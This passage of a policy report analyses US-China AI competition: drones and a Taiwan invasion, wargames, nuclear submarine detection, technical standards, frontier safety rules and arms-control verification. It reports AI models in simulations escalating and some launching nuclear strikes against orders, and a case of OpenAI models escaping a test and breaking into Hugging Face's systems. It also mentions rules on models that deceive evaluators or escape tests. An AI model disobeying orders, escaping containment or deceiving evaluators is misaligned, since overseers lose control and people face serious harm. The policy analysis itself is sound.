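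The PLA hopes that AI will make up for its officers' inexperience. Chinese strategists distrust these officers' judgement, and Bresnick thinks this explains much of the PLA's interest in systems that advise commanders. But inexperienced officers may also fail to reject a bad plan from a machine.

### A landing on Taiwan

An invasion of Taiwan would test both kinds of lead. China would have to move its troops across about 170 km of water before its greater numbers could count on land. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, propose stopping them with tens of thousands of drones in four zones:

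1. From 80 to 40 km offshore, long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles attack any ship they meet.
2. From 40 to 5 km, mines slow the landing craft while salvos of 15 to 20 drones hit them from several directions.
3. Over the last 5 km, which takes about ten minutes to cross, Taiwanese troops aim short-range drones, rockets and missiles by sight.
4. On the beach, mines block the exits while small drones strike troops and stationary craft.

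Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that Chinese jamming will cut off satellite navigation and most communications. The weapons must therefore find targets with their own sensors, and simple rules may be enough to choose among them. An underwater drone, for example, could let the first few ships pass and explode under a later one that is more likely to be valuable. Such a defence needs many weapons but only simple software. A frontier model running in a distant data centre would be of little use once communications had failed.

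Large numbers of drones would not be enough on their own. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, two or three with the drones and seven with the missiles. On these figures, Taiwan would use 33 to 50 drones or about seven missiles for each ship hit. The drones also help the missiles get through by distracting the ships' defences and using up their ammunition. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids, but its supply of cruise missiles is small.

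Early hits matter most because the same ships must cross repeatedly. By one estimate, the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, whereas the Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. If the fleet lost 20% of its remaining ships on each trip before they could unload, it would land about 15,000 troops on the first trip and 51,000 over five trips, compared with 95,000 without losses. With losses of 10%, the five-trip total would be about 70,000. Moderate losses could therefore ruin the schedule on which an invasion depends, although this calculation leaves out airborne troops and the civilian ships that China would add after securing a beach.

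That prospect would deter by denial, but Taiwan cannot yet offer it. Taiwan's annual drone output is perhaps a twentieth of its target for 2028. A proposed special budget would buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,000 drone boats by 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Portal Obronny's *Tajwan przygotowuje się na inwazję* reports that the government has since set a target of making 100,000 drones a month by 2030, about half of them for export. Doctrine is further behind than production. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that Taiwan's forces still plan to use drones mainly for scouting and for short-range strikes on troops and vehicles, and have no public plan for drone boats.

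Mass production can help the attacker too. Taiwan's defence depends on hidden launchers that fire and move before Chinese aircraft can find them. The island's air defences could make it too dangerous for pilots to circle overhead, but the PLA could search with cheap drones instead and accept the losses. Drones can also use up the other side's interceptors. American troops have sometimes fired interceptors worth millions of dollars at drones worth about $50,000, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think Tank Warns US Is Unprepared for Mass Drone Threats*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*.

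On balance, cheap drones favour the defender during the landing, because the defender can hide launchers in towns while landing craft are exposed at sea. In a war lasting many months, they favour the side that can replace them faster, currently China.

### What better models would add

Better models would be most useful before the fleet sailed. A model that combined satellite images, shipping signals and intercepted messages could detect preparations for an invasion sooner. Earlier warning would help Taiwan, which would have to lay its first minefields before Chinese aircraft began hunting its minelayers. The PLA wants similar systems to find American ships and submarines.

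In planning, models may help the attacker more. An amphibious landing follows a strict timetable, and the four-zone defence works by breaking it. If AI could quickly reassign troops and ships after each loss, the invasion might survive damage that would otherwise stop it. The PLA would need communications for that, however, and its own jamming could make them harder to maintain.

The American lead in models could matter most in cyber operations. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion of Taiwan to begin with attacks on satellites and computer networks, before any missile strike. The American head start in finding software flaws would help Taiwan only if the operators of its power stations and phone networks fixed those flaws quickly.

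China could also use cyberattacks without invading. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organisers of a recent exercise on Taiwan want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei but stop short of open war. China could instead impose a blockade or seize small offshore islands. Drones that can sink landing craft do little to deter any of these actions, so a stronger defence on the beaches could make Beijing more likely to choose them.

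### What wargames can and cannot show

No armed force has yet attempted a landing against a defender with large numbers of precision weapons, so analysts rely on games and simulations. In the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, former officials, scholars and industry experts played a single game over two days in November 2025 to test American underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 km. The drones did well at surveillance before the fighting, at dealing with mines and at swarming ships in narrow passages. But they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and the organisers concluded that they would be useful but not decisive. The results are initial, as the organisers said, because one game cannot show how often the same side would win.

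A simulation by the Mitchell Institute, an American centre for the study of air power, was more pessimistic. It tried several scenarios and found that on current plans the US Air Force could not reliably prevent an invasion by 2035, because it lacked numbers, resilience and striking power. Perspectives Med's *Confrontation sino-américaine* also quotes the French analyst Mathieu Duchâtel, who disagrees about the near term because American forces proved superior in 2026 in Venezuela and Iran, both of which had air defences from China and Russia. Duchâtel adds that American defence think tanks feel responsible for pushing their government towards a stronger posture, which is a reason to check their assumptions but does not make the simulation wrong.

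Other exercises test people instead of weapons. In July 2026 the Washington think tank CSIS had members of Congress respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, some of which used AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Such a game can reveal disagreements over when to retaliate, but not whether the attacks would work, because the organisers decide that in advance.

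*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also describes two sets of experiments that put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. In the first, from 2024, five models acted as national leaders while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. All five tended to escalate. They chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones, but most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes in violation of orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

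These experiments are a reason not to let a model decide alone. They are weaker evidence about real crises, in which a model would more likely advise officials who could overrule it. The models tested are also old, and current ones may behave differently.

All of these methods are limited by their designers' assumptions about how many drones get through, how well jamming works and which networks fail, and armed forces keep the best information on those points secret. The estimate of ten ships per raid depends on such assumptions. Games are good at exposing a plan's weak points, such as the shallow water in Aquatic Tiger, but their results do not predict who would win.

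### Why each side may overrate itself

There is no common unit for comparing a better AI model with a larger drone factory, because the value of each depends on the kind of war. American models would matter most in a short war in which communications survived, and Chinese factories in a long one in which both sides ran out of weapons. Each government could sincerely expect the kind of war that favors its own side.

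The bargaining arithmetic in the previous section shows why this is dangerous. Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, and that each believes it has a 65% chance of winning. Each then expects fighting to yield 52% of the original total (65% of the remaining 80%). Together they expect 104%, which is more than any peaceful division can provide. If each put its chances at 60%, they would expect 96% together and could still reach a deal. With a war this destructive, optimism alone rules out a peaceful deal only if the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

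Public evidence currently suggests doubt on both sides rather than overconfidence. American simulations tend to highlight American weakness. Chinese strategists distrust their officers, and purges of senior commanders have reduced the PLA's readiness, according to experts cited by Portal Obronny. But analysts who want larger budgets have a reason to sound pessimistic in peacetime, and generals who fear dismissal may give a leader a more confident assessment in a crisis.

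AI could make the misjudgement worse. The PLA has asked for systems that read news, social media and business data to predict political events. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders come to rely on these systems, Washington will need new ways to signal its intentions. For example, an American president might move a carrier as a warning, and a Chinese system might classify the move as preparation for an attack.

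Some would conclude, more reassuringly, that two partial leads offset each other. If the United States is better at finding a fleet and China is better at making the weapons to protect one, neither can count on a quick victory, and both have reason to wait. This fairly describes an invasion in the next year or two. A commander who has read the estimates above would know that drones, mines and missiles could wreck the landing, but also that Taiwan has too few of them to be sure of doing so.

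However, the two countries' leads offset each other only when they affect the same part of a conflict. An American advantage in cyber operations in the first hours does not cancel a Chinese advantage in production in the sixth month. China could also avoid a fight on the beaches by choosing a blockade. And as production grows on both sides, a balance that holds in 2026 may not hold in 2028.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) objects for a different reason, arguing that nearly equal capabilities are hazardous because China is unlikely to cooperate and the two powers would compete by lowering their standards for using AI, in war and elsewhere. It therefore recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as possible. A much larger lead might weaken the pressure to lower standards, but it would bring back the fear that could motivate a preventive attack.

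### Finding and intercepting nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive a first strike, so it weakens if submarines and mobile launchers become easier to find. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how very advanced AI might help find them by merging data from many sensors and picking out faint traces, such as the wake and slight temperature changes a submarine leaves in the water.

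Even a high chance of finding each weapon may not be enough for a first strike. Suppose a state has six missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the rival will find all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), leaving a 47% chance that at least one submarine could retaliate. But the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that revealed one submarine would probably reveal others of the same type, so a single breakthrough would be more dangerous than this calculation suggests.

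Finding a submarine depends first on sensors and ocean data, and then on the compute to process them. No model can find a submarine that has left no trace in the data. Following a submarine after it is found takes machines, and Chinese analysts have written about using large groups of long-range underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow passages. China's strength in manufacturing could matter more for this task than the American lead in models.

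The evidence that any of this works is weak. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests for software to detect submarines and for data on underwater noise, salt levels and temperature. The requests suggest serious interest, but they do not show that the PLA can track a submarine in the open ocean. Aquatic Tiger, a game about Taiwan, suggested that underwater drones are useful in narrow passages, but it did not test them against missile submarines.

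AI also helps states hide their forces. An underwater drone could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and a state could feed false images into its rival's satellite data. The Modern War Institute expects any advantage in hiding or finding forces to be brief and hard to recognise at the time. That uncertainty could discourage a first strike, since an attacker would not know whether it had found real submarines or decoys. It could also encourage both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

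A crisis over Taiwan would worsen the problem. China has good reasons to look for the American attack submarines that would sink its landing ships, but the same sensors might also find missile submarines. Washington could not be sure which type China was looking for, and might treat a search for attack submarines as a threat to its nuclear forces.

AI may help missile defences process warnings and track targets faster, but they still need enough interceptors, which factories need years to replace. A rival can respond by building more missiles. The Modern War Institute is more concerned that states worried about American missile defence might automate their retaliation. Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic system from the Soviet period, and North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. China and the United States have both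 affirmed human control over nuclear use. But a state could still give itself less time to decide whether to launch if it fears, even without proof, that a rival will soon be able to find or intercept its weapons.

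## How divided leadership shapes technical standards

Even in peacetime, national leads in AI affect the rules by which the rest of the world builds, tests and buys it. Many of these rules are technical standards, which are shared specifications that let products from different makers work together or let buyers judge them by the same test. A standard can become binding in three ways: the members of a formal body vote for it, a product spreads so widely that other makers have to make theirs compatible, or a government or large buyer requires compliance for purchase or market access.

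| Route | Who decides | Layers that give power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal vote | National standards bodies, governments or member companies | Networks and devices, where firms have working products to base proposals on | Slow, and usually voluntary |
| Adoption | Developers and customers | Models, applications and the software that runs chips | Users leave if switching is easy |
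| Purchase or market access | Governments and large buyers | Chips and cloud services that others need, or a large home market | Excluded suppliers can sell elsewhere or retaliate |

### Formal votes: humanoid robots and 6G

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each country one vote, through its national standards body. A working group of experts writes a draft, which needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. ISO's robotics committee has 33 participating members, so a draft would need 22 votes if all of them took part. Making more robots does not give China more votes, and it cannot pass a standard alone. But the country that proposes a project and submits the first text strongly influences what the others discuss.

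China is trying to do this with humanoid robots. In January 2026 work began on an ISO standard for the datasets that developers use to train and test them, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. A state-backed centre in Shanghai has played a central part, and the working group has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States. ISO still lists the document as under development, at the stage of circulating comments, although the Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026) presents the standard as already launched. It covers only general requirements, such as data quality, security and privacy. A later part that fixed data formats would matter more commercially, since makers using other formats might have to convert their data.

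China is moving faster at home. In February 2026 a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a national system of standards for humanoid robots that more than 120 institutions helped write, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). In August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading robots' abilities and rules for giving each robot a unique identifier, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By comparison, ISO's robotics committee has published 34 standards for robots of all kinds and is developing 23 more.

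SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that representatives of Unitree and AgiBot, two leading manufacturers, are vice-chairs of the ministry's committee. The companies that will have to follow the rules are therefore helping to write them. Chinese makers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total, according to the Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). That share could make Chinese national standards the world's default before ISO members vote on any standard.

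Companies cast most of the votes on mobile network standards. 3GPP, which writes the specifications, is a partnership of regional standards organisations whose members include equipment makers and network operators. In October 2021 Chinese organisations held 20 of its 56 leadership posts (18 chairs and 38 vice-chairs), American ones 12 and South Korean ones seven, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. China's share had risen from 17% in 2012 to 36%.

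More recent results are similar. Samsung now chairs the group for radio networks, and Huawei chairs the one for core networks and terminals. In the August 2025 elections listed in TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze*, companies based in China won seven of 15 posts, including one of the four chairs.

Chair posts are an imperfect measure of control. A chair runs the meetings and judges whether members agree, but cannot impose a specification on them. Companies can gain votes through subsidiaries, but 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* limits each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with at most eight through any one regional partner. It is too early to count whose proposals have shaped 6G, because the main studies will not finish until between March and June 2027, according to ATIS (2026), 3GPP's North American partner.

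China has a clearer advantage in radio spectrum, which governments coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. China has assigned the upper part of the 6 GHz band to mobile networks, while the United States has given the whole band to Wi-Fi. Rhodium Group reports that Brazil, India and countries across the EU signalled in 2025 that they would follow China. Among major markets, only Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia side with the United States. Equipment makers design radios for the bands that most customers use, so wider adoption of China's allocation will favour firms that already supply the Chinese market.

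Rhodium Group describes the Chinese strategy as developing a technology at home, showing that it works, and then using that success to shape international standards. MIIT has published a directory of more than 560 industrial uses of 5G. American politicians also believe that someone will set the rules for everyone. At a 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, Representative Jay Obernolte warned that if the United States did not set AI standards, China would (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). But American influence on standards has come more from products that people already use than from committees.

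### Adoption: Chinese open-weight models

Nvidia's CUDA, the software used to program its chips, is a good example of a de facto standard. BCG finds that most AI code in commercial use would need rewriting to run on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The cost of rewriting keeps customers with Nvidia even when another chip is cheaper.

Chinese developers have spread their models by giving them away. In 2025, users downloaded Chinese models more than 2 billion times from Hugging Face, 41% of all downloads, compared with about 1.6 billion, or 31%, for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 1.4 billion downloads. By March 2026, other developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The paper describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract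 more users.

Downloads overstate use, because one company can download the same model many times. Paid traffic is a better measure. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs customers to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese models therefore handled more than 30% of the total. The share across the whole economy may be lower, because OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices, or higher, because its records leave out companies that run the models on their own machines.

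Two Republican-led House committees investigated this trend in 2026. They began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later questioned the delivery company DoorDash. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb had used Qwen for a customer service agent and that Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. BCG's comparison of two leading models in May 2026 found a smaller ratio, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $11.25 per million tokens and Kimi K2.6 at $1.71.

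The committees' report, published on 20 November, compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE and warns that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The comparison is weak for the models themselves, because a software company can often change models by redirecting its requests and testing the results, whereas a telephone company has to send workers to replace its antennas. Many companies already run several models at once. Switching would be harder for a company that had fine-tuned a model on its own data, but still much easier than rebuilding a network. Anysphere has told lawmakers it will explore moving away from Chinese models, citing geopolitical risk, according to Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026).

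The comparison is stronger if free models lead customers to buy other Chinese products. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to try to use its models' appeal to make customers rely on Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres. For now, China has too few AI chips to equip many data centres abroad. Its developers also need revenue, and some have adopted licences that require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Less generous licences could slow the adoption the strategy depends on.

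The report's security argument is less specific. It warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren objects that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks their files for tampering. CNAS (2026) is more worried and argues that wide adoption spreads Chinese ideology and security flaws even if nobody in Beijing acts. The ideological concern has a legal basis, because Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values" (Drexel 2026, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*). A developer who adapts a Chinese model may carry over its treatment of political subjects without noticing, especially if the product is unrelated to politics.

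Uren agrees with the committees' main remedy, which is to build better American open-weight models. The committees propose public computing power, shared testing and legal access to the outputs of American frontier models for training. With that access, the government would in effect help American developers distil models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which those companies would probably resist.

### Purchasing: the American AI Exports Program

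The United States has more power where customers need its chips and cloud services. Under the American AI Exports Program, the government organises groups of US companies to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad and gives them diplomatic and financial support. A country that buys a package will probably train its engineers on CUDA and American cloud software, so one purchase can influence many later ones.

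Some US trade deals also require partners to align with US export controls. The US government considers Huawei's AI chips to contain American technology, so this requirement implicitly excludes them. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says the efforts failed under the threat of a US response. This pressure will weaken if China can make enough chips to offer buyers a real alternative.

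China has long used purchasing rules to favour domestic suppliers. Beijing reportedly told Chinese network operators to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases, and more than 90% of their 5G purchases, for Huawei and ZTE. The protected home market gave both companies the scale to compete abroad. More recently, the government has required state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

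The House committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian agencies. A wider ban could reach well beyond the government, since a contractor might drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions.

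Companies that sell in both countries may have no such choice. Apple works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. Purchasing rules can also provoke retaliation. In spring 2026 China threatened the European Union with economic measures over the EU's plans to ban Chinese telecoms equipment, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026).

### Safety rules for frontier models

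The two governments increasingly worry about the same dangers. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, as the China technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express in September 2026. It gives no outside evaluator a legal right to see a model in training.

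China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services are binding on companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and a filing with regulators before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect a service's training data and algorithms.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Developers have largely decided whom to let in. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of Claude Mythos so that the government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking abilities. The June order that cut off foreign users showed that Washington can also intervene abruptly after a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more regular system in which an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory,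 with continuing access during training.

| Rule or practice | What it covers | Stage | Who gets access | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Framework 3.0 | Self-improvement, deception of evaluators, escape from tests | Development, including training | The developer | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services in mainland China | Before and after launch, with inspection of training data | Regulators | Yes |
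| US practice in 2026 | Mainly dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | Mostly after training | The government and companies the developer chooses | No general federal duty, but export orders bind |
| Amodei's proposal | Specified dangerous capabilities | During training | An independent evaluator inside the laboratory | Not law |

China therefore has the stronger binding rules for AI services offered to the public, while Amodei's proposal would be stricter about what happens inside a laboratory. Laboratory rules matter because a model could escape or help design its successor before its release. Amodei also wants to block chip sales to China and restrict unauthorised distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a package by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

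Neither country's approach deals well with open weights. Publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service under Chinese law. Users can also often remove a model's safeguards easily, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A Chinese developer's chatbot may have passed an assessment in China, but that assessment does not cover a modified copy of the model in an American company's product.

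Open weights give outside testers unusually good access. American and British government testers could examine open-weight Chinese models without Beijing's permission. But if they find a dangerous ability, anyone who wants the model may already have a copy.

AI agents are a newer gap in China's rules. TC260 published a guide to deploying them safely in July 2026 and consulted on another for developers in September, but neither is mandatory.

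### What separate standards do to risk

Separate technologies can limit the spread of a fault. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI models and attackers find a way to extract patient records from one family of models. All 100 are vulnerable if they all use that family, but only 50 are if the other half use an unrelated one. The benefit shrinks if the two families share weaknesses, for example through distillation.

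A second supplier also helps when the first refuses service. After OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models for help, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to contain the attack. The economic case for standardising on the best product does not account for this benefit. In Asia Times, Y. Tony Yang of George Washington University argues that countries able to run and evaluate both American and Chinese systems will have the strongest bargaining position.

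Keeping the option to use either country's AI models will become more expensive. BCG expects each country's models to work best on that country's chips, so switching between them will take more engineering even where it is legal. A small country may be able to afford models from both countries but not a separate kind of data centre for each.

It is more dangerous for the United States and China to have separate safety tests than separate products. For example, American testers might restrict a model because it can break into a simulated company network, while Chinese regulators approve the same model because its content and training data meet their rules. Both would have followed their own procedures, but neither government could tell from the other's result how dangerous the model is. Washington could see the approval as careless, and Beijing could see the restriction as protectionism.

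Differing definitions of an incident could cause similar trouble. If a model escapes a test environment but does no damage, one government might report it as an incident and another might record it only as a failed test. If the first government later learned of such a case in the other country, it could suspect a cover-up. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is vulnerable to this problem.

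### A trusted coalition or shared standards

Rhodium Group wants the United States and its partners to agree on common security rules that keep untrusted suppliers out of critical networks, cloud services for critical sectors, and high-risk devices. It argues that connecting AI to factories, hospitals and power grids will give attackers many more ways in. It also argues that a large market without Chinese suppliers would give allied companies enough sales to invest and lower their costs, and that no single Western country could offer such a market. Rhodium Group would define the rules by what they protect rather than by whom they exclude, which should make them easier to defend.

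The security argument is strong for equipment that a supplier can update or control remotely. The economic argument depends on partners who do not yet agree. Many EU countries prefer China's use of the 6 GHz band to America's, and Rhodium Group itself says that harmonious policymaking is "not today's reality". The coalition could also lose customers in countries outside China and the G7+, many of which want cheap equipment. Those countries will have an estimated 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions by 2030, more than China and the G7+ combined. China would probably retaliate too, and Rhodium Group proposes automatic joint tariffs to deter it from withholding minerals.

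Drexel argues for rules that include China. The United States and the Soviet Union built controls on nuclear weapons while remaining rivals, and he thinks whoever drafts workable rules for AI will gain influence. He considers the United States better placed to draft them because of its allies and diplomatic experience. These would be shared rules on American terms, so Beijing may find them no more attractive than exclusion. Zhao is more modest, suggesting that the two governments first discuss incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups.

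The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a government can refuse to buy a rival's equipment and still use the same measurements. The United States keeps Huawei out of its mobile networks, yet Huawei chairs a 3GPP group in which Qualcomm and Apple also hold posts, and American phones follow the resulting specifications. Governments could likewise keep separate suppliers for critical systems while agreeing on what counts as an escape, a dangerous hacking ability or an incident.

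Safety tests will be harder to agree on than radio signals. Phone makers gain customers when their products work on more networks, so they have a commercial reason to compromise. An AI laboratory gains little when a rival adopts its tests, and the other side can learn how to attack from a detailed hacking test. Common definitions and thresholds are therefore a more realistic starting point than a fully shared set of tests.

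## Which risks unequal leaders can agree to manage

Common definitions would let Washington and Beijing describe a dangerous model in the same words, but they would still have to choose what to report, limit or forbid. This choice is hard for unequal leaders because the country that leads in any layer of the AI stack loses the most from a limit on that layer. Four questions help identify a subject both could accept.

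1. Would both countries suffer if the harm occurred, whoever was ahead?
2. Could each find out whether the other was keeping its word, early enough to respond?
3. What else would the evidence reveal?
4. If the subject fails on the second or third question, does a narrower part of it pass?

Agreements are not worth pursuing where the leading countries have no shared interest, because inspections cannot create one. Verifying compliance conflicts with protecting other information, because better evidence of compliance usually reveals more of that information too.

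### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

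Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, believe that this conflict explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weak points that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely show as much as the other needs to see. In 1963 one government wanted at least seven inspections and the other would allow no more than three, although they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The conflict is worst when satellites and spies cannot verify compliance, and inspectors must enter places where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

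To check that a training run at a large AI data centre stayed below an agreed size, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are being used. Daley points out that the answers would also show how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A government planning to sabotage its rival's AI projects would want the same information.

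Records that seem harmless now may reveal sensitive information later. A long series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, data on power consumption and job advertisements. Better AI makes such inferences easier, so a government has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data several years from now.

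### Two dimensions of dual-use technology

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compared how this conflict affects different technologies. Nearly everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart, so they looked at two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert it. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

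Low distinguishability means each side has to see more before it can trust the other. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because an inspector who examines one product learns about many others. Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some grades changed over time, this produced 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
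|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with few or no inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements in half the cases, some with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

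The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 belong to the second group. They needed no inspectors because any spy near the shipyard could see a battleship's guns and armour. Nuclear power belongs to the third group. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and most governments have accepted inspection. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

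Several technologies moved from one group to another as they developed, and the histories of rockets and satellites are the best evidence for the theory. In 1964 Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets, now much larger, stood at well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits.

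Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. As spacecraft became able to dock with one another, any craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. Yet the same two governments signed a second agreement on missiles in June 1979. Their relations were equally good or bad in both sets of talks, so the technology probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

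The rest of the evidence is weaker. Two of the four groups have five cases or fewer, and Vaynman and Volpe did the grading themselves. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so their data provide no direct evidence about AI chips.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the last group, which they call a dead zone for arms control. They suggest that states regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an action without entering a laboratory. However, any response then comes after the damage. Some behaviour is also hard to observe. A satellite can record a missile strike, for example, but not whether a person or a program chose the target.

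### Where the layers of AI fall

An agreement needs a narrower subject than "AI", because AI's layers differ on both dimensions. Data centres full of AI chips are easy to find, but their purpose is hard to judge from outside. The same chips may run a chatbot in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. Integration is also high. Rules on how many chips a country owns would be easier to check than rules on what it does with them.

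Model training has the same problem, but a rule that applies to training runs regardless of their purpose can avoid part of it. Daley considers an agreement under which each country would declare every run above a set amount of computing in advance and let the other monitor it. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military. A large run also needs so many chips and so much power that it produces evidence before the model is finished. But inspectors could still learn a laboratory's most valuable methods. The amount of computing is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same amount, and some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question.

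Anyone can test a model released with open weights, but nobody can recall the copies, so these models are the easiest layer of AI to examine and the hardest to restrict. Examining a model also can't show whether its next user will be a hospital or an army. Outsiders can examine less of a closed model, but its developer can still withdraw it.

Robots and drones are also in or near the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe classed early drones as distinguishable, but reclassified them once cheap commercial drones spread. They give the example of a limit on armed drones that inspectors check by visiting commercial factories. The visits would reveal how many military drones of every kind the country could build, and an enemy could use that information to choose targets. China makes most of the world's drones, so it would have the most to lose from such visits. Its lead in robots and drones is therefore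 no easier to regulate than the American lead in AI models.

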